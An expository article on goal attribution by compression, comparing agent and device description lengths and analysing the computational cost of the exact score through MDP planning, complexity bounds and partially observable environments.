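# The computational cost of attributing goals by compression in large environments

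## Attributing a goal by the length of a description

Goal attribution by compression is a way of deciding whether a goal or a mechanical rule better accounts for what a system does. An observer records the system's behaviour and describes the record in two ways. The agent description consists of a goal, the behaviour that would follow from pursuing that goal well, and corrections wherever the system departed from that behaviour. The device description maps inputs to outputs without mentioning a goal. If the agent description is shorter, the observer has reason to attribute the goal to the system, and the reason is stronger when the difference in length is larger.

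The comparison goes back to *Intentional Systems* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), which described the "intentional stance" of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational pursuer of goals. A chess player takes this stance towards a chess computer that is too complicated to trace. Dennett held that whether to take the stance depends on how well it predicts behaviour, which the length of a description measures.

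*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the idea into a calculation and reuses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws cover the whole path directly. For a thermostat, a description by goal and a description by mechanism are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at go" is a very short description of what it does.

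### A grid world and the vocabulary of planning

An object sits in the centre cell of a nine-by-nine grid, with a balloon in the middle of each side. At every time step the object moves one cell up, down, left or right. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to act from numerical feedback, each cell is a state and each move is an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. Here they are all 0 or 1, because a move to the right always takes the object one cell to the right. A reward is a function that assigns a number to states or transitions and represents a possible goal. For example, the reward for the east balloon is 1 on arrival at that balloon and 0 everywhere else. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, as the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward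 together with a discount factor.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward that arrives k steps later to a fraction γ^k of its full value. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, of a move is the expected total discounted reward from making that move and acting well afterwards. If γ = 0.9 and the goal is the east balloon, a move right from the centre allows the object to arrive at the fourth step, so the move has value 0.9³, or 0.729. A move in any other direction delays arrival to the sixth step and has value 0.9⁵, or 0.590.

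These numbers satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The value of action a in state s equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The grid has 81 cells and four moves, so there are 324 such values, each depending on others. Value iteration starts every value at zero and repeatedly updates the whole table using the right-hand side of the equation. The first sweep puts a 1 beside the balloon, the second puts a 0.9 one cell further out, and after twelve sweeps the best move has its correct value even in the farthest corner. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated sweeps converge to it. *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the uniqueness from Banach's fixed-point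 theorem.

Value iteration is a planner, a procedure that takes an environment and a reward and returns a good policy for that reward. If the goal changes from the east balloon to the north one, the planner has to fill in the table again.

Real systems make mistakes, and a single mistake would rule out a policy that gives mistakes zero probability. Two common kinds of policy allow for mistakes. An ε-greedy policy takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, however bad that action is. A soft-optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. With β = 10, the object in the centre of the grid moves right with probability 0.57 and makes each of the other three moves with probability 0.14.

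### Code length

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the comparison of descriptions with rectangles of 900 black and white dots. Some show five vertical bars, and others show the same bars under random specks. Sending a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes far fewer bits when the specks are rare, but slightly more than 900 when they obscure the bars. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one.

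Probability gives an exact measure of description length. For any probability distribution P over possible records, there is a code that assigns record x a codeword of length −log P(x), so more likely records get shorter codewords. The Kraft inequality, which limits how many short codewords a decodable code can contain, guarantees that such a code exists, as *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) explains. The quantity −log P(x) is called the code length of x. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the object in the grid moves right four times, an observer with no idea what to expect assigns each move probability 1/4 and needs 8 bits, or 5.55 nats, to describe the moves. An observer who gives each of those moves probability 0.95 needs only 0.21 nats.

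That second figure leaves out the cost of saying which policy the 0.95 comes from. A two-part code includes it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe such a code as a message between two people who both already hold the inputs: the sender transmits a hypothesis first, then the outputs encoded under that hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is a reward u. Sender and receiver share the environment and the planner (whether the planner should itself add to the bill is a separate dispute), so the receiver can run the planner on u, obtain the policy π_u and decode the actions. The total is

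$$\ell(u) - \log_2 \pi_u(\text{actions})$$

where ℓ(u) is the length of u in bits. Naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, which brings the four moves to 1.59 nats in all.

A mixture code drops the choice of a single reward. It averages the predictions of every candidate reward, meaning every reward under test as an explanation, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

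$$L_{\text{agent}} = -\log_2 \sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(\text{actions}), \qquad w_u = 2^{-\ell(u)}$$

No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking minus the logarithm turns the inequality round: for every single reward u,

$$L_{\text{agent}} \le \ell(u) - \log_2 \pi_u(\text{actions})$$

The mixture is therefore never longer than the best two-part code, and it is shorter when several rewards fit. If two equally weighted rewards predict the record equally well and the rest hardly at all, the mixture saves one bit, because the sender no longer has to specify one of the two. With N candidates the saving cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for four balloons. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes the related point that the number of bits needed to name one hypothesis from a fixed set stays constant, while the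 number needed to encode the data usually grows with the amount of data, so the bits spent on naming hardly matter for a long record.

### The compression gain

The device description gets the same treatment, with input-output rules in place of rewards. The compression gain is the difference:

$$G = L_{\text{device}} - L_{\text{agent}}$$

A positive gain favours the agent description. If the observer initially thinks agent and device are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the gain in nats equals the logarithm of the odds on "agent" after seeing the record.

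A successful trip, such as the four moves to the right, can prove little about whether the object has a goal. If the device rules are "always go up", "always go down" and so on, with the same 5 per cent allowance for slips, naming one takes 1.39 nats, encoding the moves takes another 0.21, and the gain is zero. If a wall with a gap near its top stands between the object and the east balloon, the planner finds the gap using a reward as short as before, but the direction rule needs an extra entry for every turn. The gain grows when one short reward accounts for many different actions in different situations.

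The exact score is the compression gain when the observer weighs every candidate reward in the chosen class and solves every planning problem. Orseau and colleagues computed this score for four balloons in a small grid, where the computation is easy.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues study a triangle that moves in four directions through a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. They consider four candidate rewards, one per balloon, each with weight 1/4. Each reward gives a value of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 elsewhere. They solve the Markov decision process for each reward to find the best moves from every cell. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, except that the output of interest is the total probability of the behaviour and not the reward.

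The agents are ε-greedy. Since nobody knows the right ε, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. The average has a closed form that depends only on how many of the T moves were best moves and how many moves tied for best at each step. A flawless run with a single best move at every step has probability 1/(T+1), so not knowing ε adds ln(T+1) nats to its description, about 3.3 for a run of 25 steps. Each step with two moves tied for best adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the goal does not determine which of them the triangle will make.

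The device model is a table of reflexes. It predicts each move from the kind of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty, or one of the four balloon colours) and the triangle's last move, which gives 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic tables. The model learns each reflex from the record. In a new context every move has probability 1/4; if the same move follows each time the context recurs, its probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A reflex that fires six times without exception takes 4.4 nats to encode, compared with 8.3 if every move is given probability 1/4. A loop of four such reflexes, 24 steps long, takes 17.7 nats.

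When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the device description takes 18.16 nats and the agent description 11.31. The gain is 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the device description takes 18.01 nats and the agent description 37.48, a gain of about −19.5. Blind guessing would take 25 ln 4, or 34.7 nats. The agent description is longer than that because none of the four goals predicts the moves, and it still has to encode the goals and ε.

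Inefficient behavior can still be attributed to a goal. In another run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, yet the agent description was shorter, at 72.04 nats against 83.53 for the device description. Orseau and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of reaching that balloon at all, which outweighs the wasted steps. A hundred random moves took 141.64 nats to describe as a device and 144.11 as an agent, while blind guessing takes 138.6. The sign of the gain shows only which description is shorter, not whether either is good. Here the gain is slightly negative, but neither description compresses the moves, so the result is not evidence of a mechanism.

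All of these figures depend on the two classes being compared. A device table with a longer memory, or a fifth balloon, would change them. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative to the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) stresses that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and doubts that agents and non-agents form two classes that a test could tell apart. Even if both arguments are right, the score is a definite number once an observer has fixed the rewards, the planner and the devices, though it depends on those choices. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

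### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so the simpler test of checking for optimality, without comparing code lengths, can't distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this by setting the reward to 0 for any action that the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 for any other action. No policy can total more than 0, and the observed policy totals exactly 0, so it is optimal. If it always takes the same action in the same state, it is the only optimal policy. The falling stone would therefore count as optimal, with the goal of falling exactly as it does.

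A reward of zero everywhere also makes every policy optimal, but code length alone rules it out. All moves tie under that reward, so its policy chooses at random and does not compress the behaviour. The action-matching reward is a bigger problem because it predicts the behaviour perfectly. An observer who left the reward's description out of the code length would record a large gain for any regular behaviour.

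The length penalty already in the formula is one way to solve this problem. In the nine-by-nine grid, a reward that singles out one goal cell takes log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits. An action-matching reward for an arbitrary policy must specify one of four moves in each of 81 cells, which takes 162 bits. A device description could list the same policy in the same number of bits, so the compression gain correctly falls to about zero. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, in general, a reward of this kind is about as complex as the policy it copies.

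Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a penalty on description length cannot identify the reward when the planner is also unknown. A planner that maximises a reward and a planner that minimises the negative of that reward produce the same behaviour, and their descriptions are nearly equal in length. An observer therefore cannot use length to tell whether a system is competently seeking the balloon or trying to avoid it and failing every time. The compression gain avoids this problem only because the observer has fixed the planner beforehand, an assumption that they show behaviour alone cannot justify.

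The other remedy is to restrict what a reward may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which uses a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, recommends defining rewards over variables such as the states of the grid and leaving out the system's actions. Suppose an object circles clockwise round a two-by-two block of open cells. A reward for being in those cells leaves two equally good moves at every step, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so describing the object's path takes a further bit per step for as long as it circles, while the number of bits needed with a learned reflex shrinks towards zero. If rewards could depend on actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, which is why MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. But if the variables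 leave out what a system does pursue, the score will be misleadingly low. Orseau and colleagues' experiment applies both remedies, since each of its four rewards depends only on the triangle's position and takes 2 bits to name.

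## What the exact score costs to compute

To compute the exact score, an observer has to work out how a system would behave under each candidate reward, and then add up the probabilities that the resulting policies give to the recorded moves. Suppose there are N_u candidate rewards, N_β settings of the rationality parameter and T recorded moves, and the planner needs C_plan operations to solve one problem. The total is about

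$$N_u \times N_\beta \times (C_{\text{plan}} + T)$$

The T term comes from the pass over the data, in which the observer looks up the probability of each recorded move and multiplies the probabilities. Planning accounts for nearly all the rest of the work.

Some kinds of policy let the observer plan once for all settings. An ε-greedy policy needs only the list of best moves in each state, which stays the same whatever ε is. The same goes for a soft-optimal policy whose action values assume perfect play from the next step on. MacDermott and colleagues assume instead that the system will keep making mistakes at the same rate, which puts β inside the Bellman equation:

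$$Q_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\beta(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

Their runs have a fixed number of steps, so they need no discount factor. Their algorithm improves β in small increments and reruns the planner after each one, because each new β now requires a new plan. When the reward is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it in the same loop. They tried the algorithm on a windy 4-by-10 grid and warn that it may be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

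The pass over the data, by contrast, still takes little computation when the agent class is much richer. In one run by Orseau and colleagues, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then turns off towards the green one. No single goal accounts for this path, and the agent description takes 92.14 nats against 64.49 for the device description. They then allow the goal to change at any step t with probability 1/(t+1). A running update averages over every possible sequence of goals, using the same four plans as before, and the agent description drops to 30.30 nats. The closed-form average over ε does not combine well with switching, so they use 50 fixed values of ε instead. For a run of 100 moves and four goals, this raises the look-ups from 400 to 20,000.

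### Solving one planning problem

For each state and action, value iteration averages over every possible next state. With |S| states and |A| actions, one sweep therefore takes |S|²|A| operations, where each operation is one multiplication and one addition.

The discount factor determines the number of sweeps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so a table of zeros is wrong by at most that much. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, because the only inaccurate quantity on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the value of the next state, which the equation multiplies by γ. After k sweeps the error is at most γ^k/(1 − γ). To bring it down to δ, the planner needs

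$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(1/(\delta(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the initial error in the values is at most 20. Reducing it to 0.01 means shrinking it by a factor of 2,000, which takes 149 sweeps, since ln 2,000 is 7.60 and ln(1/0.95) is 0.0513. Each sweep takes 100² × 4, or 40,000, operations, so computing the values for one reward takes about 6 million operations.

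These guarantees hold for any rewards and transition probabilities, but simple grids need less computation. If every move leads to one known cell, the average over next states has a single term and a sweep takes 400 operations. If only one cell has a reward and the run ends there, 18 sweeps are enough.

Reaching the same accuracy takes more sweeps when the goal gives more weight to later rewards. It takes 917 sweeps at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 11,500 at 0.999. Long records also need greater accuracy. With β = 10, errors of 0.01 in the action values can change the log-probability of a move by up to 0.2 nats. Over 100 moves that could add up to 20 nats, far more than the 6.85 nats that separated agent from device on the triangle's straight run to the magenta balloon. An accuracy of 0.0005 limits the total to 1 nat and takes only 58 more sweeps.

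For an ε-greedy policy, the planner has to identify the best move, and no fixed accuracy guarantees this because the values of two moves can be arbitrarily close. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs problems in which the number of value iteration sweeps needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

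Policy iteration avoids this difficulty. It solves a system of linear equations to get the exact value of the current policy, switches every state to the move that now looks best, and repeats until nothing changes. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey first presented in 1995, puts each round at about |S|³ + |A||S|² operations. For the 10 by 10 grid that is 1.04 million, so policy iteration takes fewer operations than 149 full sweeps of value iteration if it stops within five rounds. Switching one state at a time can take far longer. Littman and colleagues describe a family of problems in which that version passes through 2^(N/2 − 2) policies, where N is the number of states, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ policies for 100 states.

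### The number of candidate rewards

Six million operations take a few thousandths of a second at a billion operations per second. How long the whole score takes then depends on how many goals the observer is willing to consider. Here are the totals for the same grid, with rewards that are 1 on some squares and 0 on the others:

| Candidate rewards | Number | Operations | Time at a billion per second |
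|---|---|---|---|
| Four balloons | 4 | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| Any single square | 100 | 6 × 10⁸ | 0.6 seconds |
| Any one to three squares | 166,750 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Any one to five squares | 79 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 days |
| Every yes-or-no reward | 2¹⁰⁰ | 7.6 × 10³⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ years |

Each move leads to one known cell. Using this fact would cut these times by a factor of 100, but that would make no practical difference to the last row.

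Action values for different goals do not add, so the observer cannot solve just the 100 single-square goals and sum the results to get the values for goals that reward several squares. In the nine-by-nine grid, a move right from the centre was worth 0.729 for the east balloon and 0.590 for the west one. If both balloons carry a reward and the run ends at whichever the object reaches first, the move is worth 0.729, not the sum of 1.319. The values would add for a fixed policy, but the best policy changes with the reward, so the observer has to work out the maximum in the Bellman equation again.

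The observer also can't easily skip the long rewards, even with the length penalty. No policy can give the record a probability above 1, so the skipped rewards contribute at most their total weight. This bound helps only if that weight is small compared with the probability of the record. If the best agent description found so far takes 60 bits, the observer can safely ignore the remaining rewards only if their weights add up to much less than 2⁻⁶⁰. This condition becomes harder to meet as the record gets longer.

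The last row of the table gives the price of trying every reward separately. It is not a proof that no faster method exists.

### States made of variables

A square on a grid is an unusually simple state. In most environments, a state has to specify several features that can change independently. With n features that are each on or off, there are 2ⁿ states, and the planner's table has a row for each one. Adding one feature doubles the number of rows and quadruples the computation needed for a full sweep.

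If the 10 by 10 grid has 20 doors, each open or closed, it has about 105 million states. If every move has one known result, 149 sweeps take about a minute per reward at a billion operations per second. With 40 doors there are 1.1 × 10¹⁴ states, and storing the action values at eight bytes each would take 3.5 petabytes.

The list of goals need not grow as fast. For 40 doors, there are only 80 short rewards like "Door 7 is open", counting open and closed separately, but each still needs its own petabyte-sized table. An observer who considered every yes-or-no reward over n on-off features would have 2^(2ⁿ) candidates, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for ten features.

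### Why averaging over devices is cheap

The device description does not have this problem. The device model of Orseau and colleagues covers 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) deterministic reflex tables, plus noisy versions of each, while their agent model covers four goals, but only the agent model requires planning.

The difference comes from how the hypotheses break up. A table of reflexes consists of 24 separate choices, one for each context, and the choice in one context has no effect on the predictions in another. A sum over all 4²⁴ tables therefore turns into a product of 24 small sums with four terms each, or 96 terms in all. Orseau and colleagues average over every probability distribution on the four moves in each context, which also has a closed form. If the triangle has been in context c a total of T_c times and made move i on T_{c,i} of them, the probability of the whole record is

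$$\prod_{c} \frac{3!\,\prod_{i} T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

A reflex that fires six times without exception contributes a factor of 3! × 6!/9! = 1/84, or 4.4 nats, as in the earlier example. The observer only has to count moves. Contexts that never come up contribute a factor of 1.

The observer cannot average over rewards one square at a time, because putting a reward on one square can change the best move on every other square. The difference in computation between devices and rewards grows in large environments, because the computation for the device average depends on the length of the record, while the computation for each plan depends on the number of states, including states that the system never visited.

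### What is proved about the worst case

Value iteration might be a poor method, so complexity results that cover every possible method are also needed. Those results depend on how the observer writes down the environment.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning is P-complete when a table lists every transition probability and reward in the environment. As Littman and colleagues explain, a planner can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time. But a fast way to split the work across many processors would imply a fast parallel method for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which researchers consider unlikely.

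The polynomial method is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the values of the states. For each state and action, one inequality requires the state's value to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The smallest values that satisfy all the inequalities are the correct ones. The 10 by 10 grid has 100 unknowns and 400 inequalities. Littman and colleagues add that planning does split well across processors if the outcome of every action is certain. Grids without chance, such as the one with four balloons, are therefore comparatively easy.

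Planning with a deadline can be hard even when the table is short. The best move can depend on the number of steps left as well as the current state, whereas without a deadline some best policy always depends on the current state alone. A deadline of a trillion steps takes only 40 binary digits to write. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that planning with a deadline written in binary is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

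Balaji and colleagues pose the problem as a yes-or-no question about whether a given action is a best first move. An observer who scores a single recorded move has to answer the same question. With one candidate reward, four actions and a fixed ε of 0.1, the move has probability at least 0.225 if it is a best move and at most 0.1 if it is not, so its code length gives the answer. A fast method for computing the length of the agent description would therefore also solve the planning problem quickly, so computing the score is hard whenever planning is.

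Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning is also EXPTIME-complete if the observer describes the environment compactly, by variables and rules for how they change. Exponential time is enough because the observer can write out all 2ⁿ rows and use linear programming. Proofs that it can be necessary usually take the form Balaji and colleagues describe, in which a short description stands for a structure large enough to hold the whole computation of a machine running for exponential time.

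These EXPTIME results are unconditional because the time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, and an EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. The theory goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, and Stearns's later paper with F. C. Hennie still gives the tightest known separation, according to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)*.

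The unconditional result for compact descriptions depends on plans that can run for exponentially many steps. If the number of steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description, Littman found that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and PSPACE differ. The polynomial case covers an observer who uses a discount factor of 0.95 and needs values to within 0.01, because everything after the first 149 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total.

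All of these bounds concern the worst case, and many compact environments are easy. If each of 40 switches has its own controller and its own contribution to the reward, the planner can solve 40 tiny problems instead of one with 2⁴⁰ states. Knowing where the system starts can also help, because many states may be out of reach. (Hiding part of the state from the system makes the worst case harder still.)

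### The results of late 2026

The bounds above still hold, although several long-standing assumptions about hard problems were refuted in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables. In October OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation.

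Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported, although *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out that they may still be true. The EXPTIME bounds never relied on the hypothesis and would hold even if P were proved equal to NP. That question was still open in November, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

The new algorithm does not offer a general shortcut for planning either. Although it also counts a formula's solutions, which seems similar to the observer's task of adding up 2¹⁰⁰ rewards, translating another problem into 3-SAT can add a great many variables. Fortnow and Gasarch explain that this is why the algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which is a route-planning problem.

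A second result applies to explicitly listed environments. The older polynomial-time methods for linear programming are only weakly polynomial, meaning they may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the question of whether such an algorithm exists one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Littman and colleagues had already observed that one would give a strongly polynomial planner.

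An earlier guarantee of the kind, for a fixed discount factor, came from Ye's analysis of policy iteration. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) gives his limit on the number of rounds, which is proportional to

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{|S|}{1-\gamma}$$

and so grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The linear programming route has no such term, because the discount factor is just one more number in the inequalities. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games that involve chance but no hidden information, which extends the good news to environments with an opponent.

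A strongly polynomial planner makes the exact score only modestly easier to compute, because it still has to read the whole table, which covers 10¹⁴ states when there are 40 doors. It may not be faster on small tables either. Littman and colleagues noted that people rarely used the polynomial-time linear programming methods of their day because they were so slow in practice.

### All computable rewards

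Orseau and colleagues also define a universal version, which replaces the finite list of candidates used so far with every reward function that a computer program can calculate, weighted by the length of its program. They describe this as "inverting" AIXI, a theoretical agent that does best on average over all computable environments.

No algorithm can compute the universal score, because the observer would have to know which programs eventually produce an output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this. For the device description, the observer can run all the programs side by side and add each contribution as it arrives. The sum rises towards the correct value, so the estimated code length can only fall, but the observer never knows how far it still has to fall. This does not work for the agent description, because a reward value that arrives late can change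 which move is best, and the estimate can then go up or down. Orseau and colleagues mention a computable alternative, the speed prior, which also takes a program's running time into account.

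## Partially observed environments

In every grid so far, the moving object could see which cell it was in. Most systems see less. A robot's camera doesn't show what is behind a closed door, and a card player can't see the other players' hands. The standard model for these cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and reward, plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The system has to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far.

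Hidden states make the exact score harder to compute for two reasons. The planner has to find a good action for every belief state (a probability distribution over the hidden states), and there are infinitely many belief states. The observer also has to infer what the system believes, because the same action can serve different goals under different beliefs.

### Planning over belief states

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses the tiger problem, which has only two hidden states, as one of its test cases. A tiger is behind either the left or the right door, and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening reveals the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again.

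After taking action a and observing z, the system updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto P(z \mid s',a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. If the two sides start out equally likely, one growl from the left raises the probability of "tiger on the left" to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or 0.97, while a growl from the right would bring it back to 0.5. The expected reward for opening the right door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, after one growl from the left and about 6.7 after two. Under the best policy, the agent therefore listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

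The Bellman equation keeps its form, with beliefs in place of states:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_z P(z \mid b,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(b',a')$$

Value iteration can't fill in a table with a row for every belief. Rounding each probability to a whole percent gives 101 rows for two hidden states, but 4.3 trillion for ten.

The planner could work with histories of actions and observations instead of beliefs, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps that the plan covers. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so each step multiplies the number of histories by six. There are 60 million histories of ten steps and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ of twenty. A five-step plan must specify an action for each of the 31 possible sequences of growls heard so far, including the empty one, so there are 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, different plans. Beliefs help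 because many histories lead to the same one. Twenty rounds of listening can produce about a million sequences of growls but only 21 different beliefs, because the belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls heard on the left and on the right. In other problems, nearly every history can lead to a different belief.

### What is proved about planning with hidden states

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, the 1987 paper that also proved the P-completeness result, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time planner that always finds the best policy would therefore exist only if P equals PSPACE. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, a system probably could not carry out the best policy with polynomial time and memory during the run. If there are no observations,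 a plan is a single list of actions and the problem is NP-complete.

Considering only policies with short descriptions makes the problem somewhat easier, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is complete for the class NP^PP. Even calculating the expected reward of a given policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm solves the exact problem. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given total, with or without a discount factor.

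Approximation is still possible with a discount factor. When γ is 0.95, a planner can get within 0.01 of the best total by searching every history of 149 steps, the same cut-off as before. With six branches per step there are about 10¹¹⁶ such histories, so the search is finite but too large to be practical. Searching further ahead narrows the range that contains the best total, but if that total exactly equals the threshold in the question, the search never resolves the question. This is why the exact problem can be undecidable even though the approximate one is decidable.

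Without a discount factor, even approximation can be impossible. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) studied systems that must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total cost. They proved that approximating this cost is undecidable when costs can be any integers. If every cost is positive, approximation is decidable, although the lowest expected total cost can be doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

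These results give the observer a reason to prefer soft-optimal policies to ε-greedy ones. Suppose a system can either take a fixed payment or enter an infinite-horizon POMDP. An ε-greedy policy with a small ε gives "enter" a high probability only if entering is worth more than the payment. An observer who could always compute that probability could therefore decide whether entering is worth more, a problem that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved undecidable. Under a soft-optimal policy, a small error in the action values causes only a small error in the code length, so the observer can approximate the code length as closely as desired if rewards are discounted.

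Although the theorems cover all possible environments, many particular ones are manageable. Point-based planners compute values only at a sample of beliefs that the system can reach, and some have found reasonably good policies for problems with hundreds of thousands of states. Kara and Yüksel's *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* reviews error guarantees for two other approximations: rounding beliefs to a finite grid and remembering only a window of recent history. The guarantees for the window rely on the initial belief's effect fading as observations accumulate.

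### Separating goals from beliefs

A robot faces two closed boxes, one containing a coin and the other a key, and goes to the left box. It may want the coin and believe the coin is on the left, or it may want the key and believe the key is on the left. The two explanations still fit equally well if it makes the same trip ten times without seeing inside either box.

If the observer weighs all four pairs of goal and belief equally and allows a 5 per cent chance of a slip on each trip, the agent description of the ten trips takes 1.74 bits. A device description that chooses between "always go left" and "always go right", with the same allowance for slips, also takes 1.74 bits, so the gain is zero. An observer who assumes that the robot believes the coin is on the left also gets 1.74 bits, but assigns almost all the probability to the robot wanting the coin, which is the wrong goal if the assumption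 is false.

New evidence can distinguish between the explanations. If someone shows the robot that the coin is in the right box and the robot then goes right, that trip favours "wants the coin" over "wants the key" by 19 to 1. The observer has to know what the robot saw to draw this conclusion.

The agent description therefore needs a third part, the prior belief b₀ that the system held before its first observation:

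$$\ell(u) + \ell(b_0) - \log_2 \pi_{u,b_0}(\text{actions} \mid \text{observations})$$

Specifying a prior to the nearest percentage point takes 6.7 bits over two hidden states and 42 bits over ten. Naming one of the four balloons took only 2 bits.

Leaving out the cost of the prior would let almost any behaviour pass as the pursuit of a goal. Suppose a robot opens ten boxes in an arbitrary order. The goal "find the coin" predicts that order perfectly if the robot's prior ranks the boxes in the same way. There are 10! possible orders, so specifying the ranking takes 21.8 bits, exactly what a device description needs to list the order directly. An observer who ignored the prior would record a gain of about 20 bits for a meaningless sequence. (Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for measuring agency likewise penalises a complex prior.)

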